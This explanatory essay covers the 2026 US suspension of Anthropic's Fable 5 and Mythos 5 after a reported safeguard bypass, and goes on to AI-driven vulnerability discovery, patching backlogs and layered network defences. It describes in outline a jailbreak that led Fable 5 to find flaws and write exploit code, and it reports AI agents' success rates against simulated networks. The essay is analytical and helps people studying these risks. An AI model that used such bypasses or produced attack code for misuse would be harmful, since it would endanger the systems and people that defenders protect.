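At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it withdrew both models from everyone that night.

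Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the government. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it enabled a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The government had given it only verbal evidence.

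Anthropic later tested this claim on older and weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, also said the prompts supported defensive work.

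Some observers doubted that the bypass was the real reason. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists two other explanations circulating at the time. One was that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. The other was Anthropic's ongoing dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company tried to limit military uses of Claude.

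On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of trusted American partners to use Mythos 5 again. The permission included foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to warn it quickly of any serious bypass.

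### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly govern goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The regulations let the department send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national.

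The regulations also contain the idea of a "deemed export". If a company in California releases controlled technology to a French engineer in the next office, the law treats this as an export to France. The rule makes sense for blueprints or source code, which the engineer could memorise or copy. Whether it applies to an AI model depends on what the user receives. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control:

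| Object of control | Foreigners affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mostly Anthropic's own staff | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous outputs, such as attack code | Users who obtain those outputs | The letter covered whole models and did not specify any outputs |
| All use of the model | Every foreign user | Export rules have not traditionally covered remote use of software |

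Rozenshtein, a law professor, considered the legal basis at least plausible. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. The Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

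The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

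In the letter, Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a small group of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the ban to citizens of allied countries too. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### Effects and coincidences

The most direct effect was that defenders of computer systems lost two tools. The European Union negotiated for weeks to get an offer of access, then lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The loss may have been smaller for Glasswing partners who already had Mythos Preview, because Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

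Attackers also lost access to Fable 5, including any who had independently found the bypass. But if Anthropic's tests are right, attackers could get the same help from models that stayed online.

The order ended, but the fix still causes a small, less visible problem for ordinary users of Fable 5. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming.

Within days of the order, China's Z.AI released its open-weight model GLM-5.2. Some critics of the order treated the release as proof that it had failed. Krikorian is more careful, writing in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the new Chinese models did not prove parity with Mythos. The order cannot have created GLM-5.2's abilities, since Z.AI must have trained the model beforehand. GLM-5.2 performed like closed models four to seven months older, so it was not a full replacement. The release does show that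 an order to one American company did not restrain developers elsewhere.

The order also gave foreign customers a reason to worry about depending on American AI. Froman describes their choice as one between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open models, largely Chinese, that are slightly behind. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that such fears were already strong in Europe and Canada before June. The order therefore probably intensified a shift that was under way, but it is much harder to say how many customers it drove away.

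### Arguments over the order

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they argued that the problem Amazon had found also existed in other leading models and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. Some experts also feared that companies might eventually remove their products' ability to find vulnerabilities rather than risk losing the products, which would deprive defenders of that ability everywhere.

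Bruce Schneier thought the government had focused on the wrong problem. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he writes that the danger comes from the general growth of AI capabilities, and that a group had already matched Fable's performance by combining several cheaper models. He wants public funding for open models and for harnesses that balance capability against safety. This would give the public more say over AI, but it would not stop anyone from using a more dangerous model.

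The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to any use of export controls on hosted software. When the United States exports weapons, officials can check serial numbers and visit the warehouse. A user of an AI model may have given only an email address, can disguise their location with a VPN, and can ask an American friend to pass on the answers. R Street is right that Anthropic could not have enforced a ban on foreigners alone. But a developer can still control access through its servers, and cutting off everyone worked immediately.

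The best defence of the order is that, by June 12, a company that had invested in Anthropic, and so had little reason to exaggerate, had shown officials a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Only those safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for general release. The bypass was narrow, but it might have led to a broad one. Britain's AISI had already made some progress towards a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find one. Officials could also reverse a suspension, unlike the damage from a successful attack on a power grid.

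On this view, even a short delay had some value because it gave Anthropic time to block the technique and government researchers time to test the fix. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, called the shutdown reckless but accepts that export controls can provide "friction and time". He was also inclined to believe the people who had seen the official briefings on the threat.

This defence justifies a temporary suspension better than it justifies the order Commerce wrote. A ban based on nationality would have let an American criminal keep using the bypass, while shutting out foreign employees who might have helped to fix it. The ban better suited another of the administration's worries, that China would get access to Mythos. The government also did not restrict GPT-5.5, although Anthropic reported that it could do the same things. Unlike Project Glasswing, the order gave defenders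 no head start, because they lost the models along with everyone else. The partial restoration on June 26 returned to the Glasswing approach, but only for American organisations.

The effect of export controls also depends on how strong a jailbreak must be before the government may act. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough, no developer could release a new model, because all current safeguards have such weaknesses. A government might reasonably set a stricter standard for models with unusual hacking ability, but it would need to define that standard.

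### A voluntary framework

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed a much milder executive order. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directed security agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the NSA would use it to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, but AI companies objected that this would slow them down in competition with China.

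The executive order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence for releasing an AI model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers did not take part or the review was too short to reveal the risks.

On June 26, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public, at the government's request. It told the government who the partners were. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

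The administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps taken since April together amount to licensing, though no single step does. In its view, a developer that has watched the government force a rival's product offline will hesitate to refuse a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

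Still, no statute requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model, and Anthropic did not lose its models for refusing to join the framework, which did not yet exist. But this legal difference may be of little use to a company that depends on official goodwill. In some respects the company is worse off than under a formal system, where it could read the requirements and appeal against a refusal. The Foundation for American Innovation doubted that even the administration knew what would satisfy it. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could show favouritism, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other.

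Few of these critics would deny the government this power altogether. Anthropic said on the day it lost its models that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, under a process set out in law and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and suggests that Congress let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review.

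## Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do

Once users install a patch, attackers can no longer exploit the flaw it fixes, even if restrictions on AI don't reach them. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but this protects users only once the flaws are fixed.

### From discovery to installation

A flaw normally goes through six steps before users are safe from it. Maintainers are the people who look after a program's code.

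| Step | What happens | Where AI helps | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone finds a possible flaw | Models search large amounts of code | Very little |
| Confirmation | Someone checks that the flaw is real and how serious it is | Models reproduce the flaw and write a test exploit | Experts recheck, because models raise false alarms |
| Private report | The finder tells the maintainers but not the public | Models draft the report | Maintainers read it, along with many others |
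| Patch | Maintainers change the code | Models propose a fix | Maintainers check that it works and breaks nothing else |
| Release | The maker publishes a new version | Models help with testing | Makers of other affected products may need to prepare too |
| Installation | Users update their machines | Models could test the update on a copy of the user's system | Users lack staff or fear a breakdown, and some devices cannot take updates |

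By convention, people who find a software flaw keep its details private for 90 days. If a patch comes out sooner, they publish the details about 45 days after it, to give users time to install the patch.

AI has helped most with discovery. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that several partners in Project Glasswing were finding flaws more than ten times as fast with the Mythos Preview model as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical in severity. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

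Once a flaw is found, the speed of reviewing and patching it depends on how much work people can do. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws from open-source software but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* describes the same shortage of people across the industry. Dips in the number of published flaws are often due to people being on holiday or ill.

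Finding flaws faster does little good if a later step is the bottleneck. If a project receives 200 valid reports a month and can fix 100 flaws, its backlog grows by 100 a month. If AI raises the number of reports to 2,000 and the project can still fix only 100, its backlog grows by 1,900 a month. Poor AI-written patches make the problem worse because somebody has to review them. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, stepped back for this reason.

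But AI can also help developers catch up. In November, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, passed on a colleague's report that fixes in one part of the kernel now outpaced new bug reports. AI had driven much of the recent repair work. Torvalds thought most other parts had not reached that point, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026).

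### Project Glasswing's results

Anthropic's best-known figure from May is that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It did not publish how many of those had been fixed. Its separate figures for open-source software cover more of the steps between finding a flaw and fixing it.

| Flaws counted | Found by AI | Next step | Known fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws, Anthropic and partners, May | More than 10,000 | Not published | Not published |
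| Open-source flaws of all severities, May | 23,019 | 1,596 reported to maintainers | 97 |
| Open-source flaws rated serious, May | 6,202 | 530 reported to maintainers | 75 |
| Open-source flaws of all severities, November | 37,966 | 7,349 listed in a public ledger | 217 |

In May, maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them but only 0.4% of those the model had found. The lower figure is a poor measure of how maintainers respond, because they had not yet heard about most of the flaws. Many of the reports were also less than 90 days old.

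Most of the 23,019 possible flaws were unconfirmed. Anthropic and six outside firms had checked 1,752 of those that the model rated as serious. They judged 91% to be real and 62% to be both real and serious.

Coopersmith (2026) points out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that Anthropic uses "disclosed" for flaws reported to maintainers, not for flaws made public. As of May, entries in the public ledger did not name the project or the type of bug until the project had fixed it, so the 7,349 entries are not a list of targets for attackers.

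The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis of Anthropic's ledger by the researcher Patrick Garrity. In about two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. About 1,650 of the ledger's entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Of the remaining 5,276, 217 (4%) were listed as fixed.

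The true number of fixes is higher than the ledger shows. The ledger omits repairs that Glasswing partners make to their own products, and Anthropic can miss open-source patches that maintainers release without a public notice. Anthropic also updates the ledger only occasionally. In September, its dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202 (Garrity 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

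VulnCheck sells information that helps customers decide which flaws to patch first, so it benefits if they conclude that finding more flaws is not enough. But its main figures come from Anthropic, and they support VulnCheck's complaint that flaws are being found much faster than they are fixed.

VulnCheck's argument that Anthropic exaggerated the danger is weaker. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 flaws (0.45%), but attackers exploit few published flaws of any kind. Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, and the US cyber security agency CISA counted more than 67,000 published by late September. That is a rate of about 0.2%. The two rates rely on different lists of exploited flaws, and two cases are too few for a firm comparison. Patching may also have prevented some attacks.

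Garrity's comparison of severity ratings shows a bigger problem. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and maintainers called 51.3% serious. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would spend time on minor flaws while more dangerous ones waited.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (June 2026) criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that outsiders would need to check its claims, and found it odd that so few flaws had patches. Anthropic has a good reason not to describe flaws that attackers could still use, but that does not explain why its own totals for completed fixes are inconsistent.

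### Why Firefox and curl had different experiences

Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over networks. Of five early findings from Mythos, he confirmed only one as a vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms. By November he had received 45 reports. VulnCheck gives the status of 34 of them. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities, and nine still awaited assessment.

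Anthropic claims in its ledger that 94.2% of checked findings are real, but that figure may not apply to the reports curl received. In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything. Maintainers get reports sooner this way, but they have to weed out the false alarms.

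Part of the difference may come from how many flaws the programs contained. Suppose a scanner examines 1,000 suspicious places in a program, catches 90% of the real flaws and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless places. If the program has 200 flaws, the scanner reports 180 of them and 16 false alarms, so 92% of its reports are correct. If the program has only ten flaws, the scanner reports nine of them and about 20 false alarms, so only 31% of its reports are correct. The same scanner can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a program that has few flaws left after careful checking.

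It also matters who fixes the flaws. Mozilla could find a flaw, confirm it, fix it and ship the update within one organisation, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers who receive reports from strangers. Customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, and Anthropic's explanation is that they were mostly fixing their own code.

### How attackers learn from patches

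Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. They compare the old and new versions of a program to find the code that changed, work out what mistake the change corrects, and write an exploit for machines that still run the old version. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 did this in Lee's experiment with Firefox.

Google's researchers think attackers may now be doing the same. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that the researchers attribute this year's rise in exploited flaws to faster attacks on dangerous flaws, not to a surge in zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

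In one case, an AI agent run by a security company found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Within four days of the flaw's disclosure, Google saw a group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups followed within seven days. Users had little time to install the fix, though the case does not prove that those attackers used AI.

Alexander Leslie of the security firm Recorded Future put the average time to exploit a flaw at 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 hours the year before (Carrier Management, 2026). If a tenth of the unpatched servers in a hypothetical network of 10,000 install the fix each day, 9,000 are still vulnerable after one day and 7,290 after three. An attacker who is ready after one day instead of three has about 23% more targets. If automatic updates got the fix to nine in ten servers within a day, only 1,000 would still be vulnerable by then.

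Open-source developers often write a fix in public before releasing the new version. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn the clues in a public fix into a working exploit. If so, keeping a vulnerability report private protects users less than it used to, and projects need to release fixes sooner after writing them.

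Leaving flaws alone is no safer. When several groups have similar models, an attacker may well find the same flaw independently, and then users have no patch to install. But a software maker that publishes a fix before customers can install it gives attackers a head start.

### 100,000 disclosures and a week of outages

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. VulnCheck had counted 93,450 four days earlier, so the exact date depends on the counting method. In September, experts had expected only 96,000 for the whole year.

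More disclosures do not necessarily mean more danger. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the increase to organisations clearing old backlogs, wider use of GitHub's system for security notices, and growth in the amount of software. Reporting habits also affect the count. According to Epoch AI (2026), Linux's developers began assigning their own entries in the public catalogue in 2024 and then recorded thousands of bug fixes carried over to older versions.

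The number of disclosures gives a rough idea of the work that maintainers and users face. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update in July, and Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the bugs Mythos had found. In a survey of 308 people working on security, the most common reason for delaying a fix was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). The survey results come from OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026), a guest post by the chief executive of one of the sponsors.

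Major outages in mid-November seemed to confirm the fear that fixes would break things. Microsoft's email service failed for almost 24 hours, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded all flights in the United States, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA also had failures. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that banks and the NSA linked the outages to hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found.

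The published explanations support only part of that account. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the outages to "maintenance and technical changes", a broader category than security patches. The FAA's failure followed work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable. Chase blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update, but neither company publicly linked the cause to a vulnerability. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the failures.

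The timing of the November outages may also be partly chance. Downdetector, which collects users' complaints about failing services, received 6.4 million reports from the United States in a week, four times the usual number. But *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Downdetector's research director, Mark Giles, saw nothing linking the outages. In Downdetector's American and British data, outages have become less common since about 2022. Rushed patching can break systems, but the November outages are weak evidence of how often it does.

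### How many flaws are left

If defenders could find and fix nearly all the flaws in important software, attackers would run out of flaws to exploit. In 2014, Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. *software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, a post to a security mailing list, explains that removing one of six flaws takes away a sizeable share of an attacker's openings, while removing one of six thousand hardly matters.

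*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws. It quotes the security analyst Dan Geer, who thought flaws were scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them, and Schneier, who thought they were plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing the easy ones would still help a great deal.

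Geer (2019) cites the security company Veracode's finding of 0.1 vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a program with 10 million lines would contain about 1,000 vulnerabilities. A determined company could fix that many, though its programmers would keep adding new code.

Errata Security's *vulns are sparse code is dense* (2016) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Flaws may be sparse in any one program, so intensive work on a browser or an encryption library makes it much safer. But there is an enormous amount of software, and programmers add flaws to it faster than anyone can remove them. On this view, defenders might find and fix all the flaws in Firefox but not those in every hospital device.

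AI models have found thousands of new flaws in some of the world's most closely audited programs, which shows that earlier audits missed a great deal. Empirical Security's *The Knowing Machine* takes these discoveries as proof that the supply of flaws is endless, but a large, finite supply would produce the same burst of discoveries when a better tool arrived.

The overlap between separate searches tells us more about how many flaws exist. If one team finds 100 flaws, a second finds 80, and 40 are the same, the second team has found 40% of the first team's flaws. It has probably found about 40% of all the flaws too, which suggests a total of 80 ÷ 0.4 = 200. If the teams had found only one flaw in common, the estimate would be 8,000.

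Duplicates made up about 22% of the entries in Anthropic's ledger by November, so searchers seem to be finding many of the same flaws. But the overlap may arise because similar models find the same easy flaws, in which case the estimate of the total number of flaws would be too low. Some duplicates may also come from Anthropic reporting one flaw twice.

Even if the supply is finite, fixing most of it may not be enough. Suppose an attacker holds a number of flaws drawn at random from all those in a target's software. If defenders have fixed a share q of all flaws, the chance that at least one of the attacker's n flaws still works is

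1 − q^n

| Share of all flaws fixed | Attacker holds 5 | Attacker holds 20 | Attacker holds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 41% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

If an attacker knows of 20 flaws in a piece of software, any one of which would let them in, fixing 90% of all its flaws lowers the chance of a break-in only from 100% to 88%. Fixing 99% lowers it to 18%. A project could therefore fix most of its flaws before its users were much safer.

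Attackers often have to combine flaws, for example one to get into a browser and another to take over the computer. If the attacker in the example needs any two of the 20 flaws to work, the chance of success is 61% when defenders have fixed 90% of flaws and less than 2% when they have fixed 99%. The random draw is also an assumption. If attackers and defenders use similar models, defenders will tend to fix the same flaws that attackers hold, and the risk will be lower than in the table, but an attacker who specialises in obscure flaws has better odds.

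### When both sides search harder

AI gives attackers and defenders a similar ability to search for software flaws. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models the expected success of an attack as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's. It examines how expected success changes as both investments grow in a constant ratio.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and of attacks that exploit software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. When both sides have invested little, extra effort helps the attacker find places the defender has not covered. Once the defender has covered nearly everything, the attacker has few gaps left. Their simplest illustration is a border wall. A wall along the whole border is much more than twice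 as useful as a wall along half of it, because an invader can walk around the shorter one.

A simplified version for software uses a program with ten flaws. Each side finds each flaw with the same probability p, independently of the other side, and defenders immediately fix whatever they find. An attack works if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed. For a single flaw the chance of that is p(1 − p), so for ten flaws the attacker's chance of success is

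1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

As AI raises the share of flaws each side finds from 1% to 50%, the attacker gains, and beyond 50% the defender does. With 1,000 flaws instead of ten, each side would have to find 99.99% of them before the attacker's chance of finding one the defender missed fell back below 10%. The answer to Schneier's question therefore affects how long the dangerous period lasts.

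Glasswing's record shows why the assumption of immediate repair matters. If both sides find 99% of the ten flaws but defenders fix only half of what they find, the attacker's chance of success is 99.9%, compared with 9% if defenders immediately fix every flaw they find. More powerful search does not bring the safer period if the backlog of unfixed flaws keeps growing.

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects AI to favour the defender for new software, because developers can find and fix flaws before release. He is less sure about older software, because writing a reliable patch takes more testing and a broader understanding of the program than finding the flaw does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to decide which side has the advantage, since helping the defence is sensible either way.

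### Removing whole classes of flaw

Developers can also prevent many flaws at once by using a memory-safe language such as Rust, Go or Java. In C and C++, programmers manage a program's memory themselves, and a mistake may let an attacker read or overwrite data. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Microsoft has traced about 70% of its security flaws to such mistakes, and Google's Chrome team has traced about 70% of its serious security flaws to them.

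Google's Android operating system provides some of the best evidence that memory-safe languages reduce vulnerabilities. Google started writing more of Android's new code in these languages and left most of the old code in place. The share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory mistakes fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024 and less than 20% in 2025. Changing only the new code had a large effect because the old code became safer over time as developers found and fixed its flaws.

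In November 2025, Google reported finding one potential memory vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Android's Rust code and fixing it before release. It estimated that C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million lines, or 5,000 in the same amount of code. The comparison is not exact, because the older code does different jobs and people have searched it for longer, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

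Memory safety does not prevent logic errors, such as accepting a forged certificate from a fake bank website. Mythos Preview found this kind of error in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. Java is memory-safe, yet a major flaw in it came to light in November.

Formal verification can also rule out some errors of logic. Developers specify exactly what a program should do, then write a mathematical proof that the code meets the specification, and a computer checks the proof. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Its original proof, completed in 2009, took about 200,000 lines to cover about 8,700 lines of C. In a later DARPA test, hackers who started with control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not reach the flight controls, which seL4 kept separate.

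At seL4's ratio of 23 lines of proof per line of code, a program with 10 million lines would need about 230 million lines of proof. Developers therefore mostly verify small, critical components. Firefox, for example, has used verified encryption code since 2017.

AI could make verification take much less work by writing the proofs. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof, because the proof checker rejects any step that does not follow. But people still have to check that the specification describes what they want, and a proof can fail to protect them if the hardware violates the proof's assumptions.

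## Protecting organisations when flaws remain

Some organisations take months to install a patch, and some machines will never get one. Hospitals, utilities, schools and local governments therefore need defences that still work after an attacker exploits a flaw.

### Why patches arrive late

A hospital scanner can keep working for years after the maker of its software stops issuing updates. The hospital must then keep using a vulnerable machine or buy a new one. Even when an update exists, the hospital may have to wait for the scanner's manufacturer to approve it. A water company also has trouble updating the computers that control its pumps, because it cannot stop the water supply for an afternoon to test a patch.

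In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University describe the systems behind critical infrastructure as fragile, understaffed and required to run continuously. Operators of such systems can reasonably delay installing an update, because a bad update may stop operations tomorrow, while an attacker may never find the flaw it was meant to fix.

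It is often unclear who is responsible for fixing a flaw. A hospital may own a scanner while the manufacturer controls its software and a contractor runs the network, so each can assume that another is dealing with the problem. Cost is also a factor, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Cyber chief* (2026) that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed.

Many weaknesses have little to do with patches. NSA and CISA listed the ten most common configuration mistakes that their testers and incident teams had found in networks. Only one of the ten is poor patching, and the others include unchanged default settings, ordinary accounts with administrator powers, too little monitoring, and weak multi-factor login. The agencies found such mistakes even in large organisations with mature security.

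### An intrusion into a hospital

Suppose a hospital receptionist types a password into an intruder's fake login page. If the hospital requires only a password, the intruder can now log in. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical key, which the intruder does not have. It gives no protection if the intruder gets in through a flaw in the hospital's web server.

An intruder using a stolen account can do whatever that account can do. Under the principle of least privilege, each account can reach only what its user's job requires. A receptionist's account, for example, can open the appointment book but not the pharmacy system or the controls for the backups.

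The intruder next looks for other machines. Segmentation divides the network into parts and limits the traffic between them. The scanner that nobody can patch might accept connections only from the archive that stores its images, so an intruder on the reception desk's computer could not reach it directly.

All this activity leaves traces. Monitoring software can flag a receptionist's account that tries to contact 400 machines at three in the morning, for example, but somebody has to see the alert and disconnect the computer.

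If the intruder still locks the patient records, the hospital can restore them from offline backups, which the intruder cannot reach through the network. Backups do not stop a gang from threatening to publish records it has stolen.

A hospital that can restore 20 of its 300 servers a day needs 15 days to restore them all, so it has to know which ones to restore first. Rehearsing the restoration can reveal that the backups are incomplete, or that no other system works until the login system is running. In summer 2026, Ohio held a four-day exercise in which the National Guard, state agencies and companies practised defending against simulated attacks, according to Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026).

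These defences are strongest when they fail independently. If an intruder has to get past four independent barriers and each stops half the attempts that reach it, about 6% of attempts succeed. If a stolen administrator password opens three of the four, 50% succeed.

CISA (2024) describes something close to this at a US government civilian agency. A red team, which attacks with permission to test defences, broke in through an unpatched web server. It took over that part of the network but could not enter the Windows part from there because it had no login details. Meanwhile, it got into the Windows part by phishing, found unsecured administrators' credentials there and gained control of the agency's most sensitive systems. It also crossed into a partner organisation that the agency's network trusted. The agency's defenders noticed nothing during this first phase.

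eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes another test, in which one good defence helped but was not enough on its own. At an infrastructure operator, software that watches each machine for malicious activity contained the red team's first foothold. The testers then continued from a position inside the network and found routes to privileged systems through badly configured accounts and cloud settings.

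### AI attackers on defended networks

Both of those tests used human attackers. Britain's AISI has tested AI attackers on simulated networks with very different levels of protection.

| Range | Protection | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | No defensive software | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 in April, 6 of 10 for a newer version in May |
| Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment | No defensive software | Mythos Preview: none in April, 3 of 10 for the newer version in May |
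| Doing Life | Antivirus, patched machines, signed network traffic | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10; Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Antivirus-type protection on each machine, signed or encrypted traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, no planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the May results, and *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) describes the protections on Doing Life. None of the ranges had human defenders.

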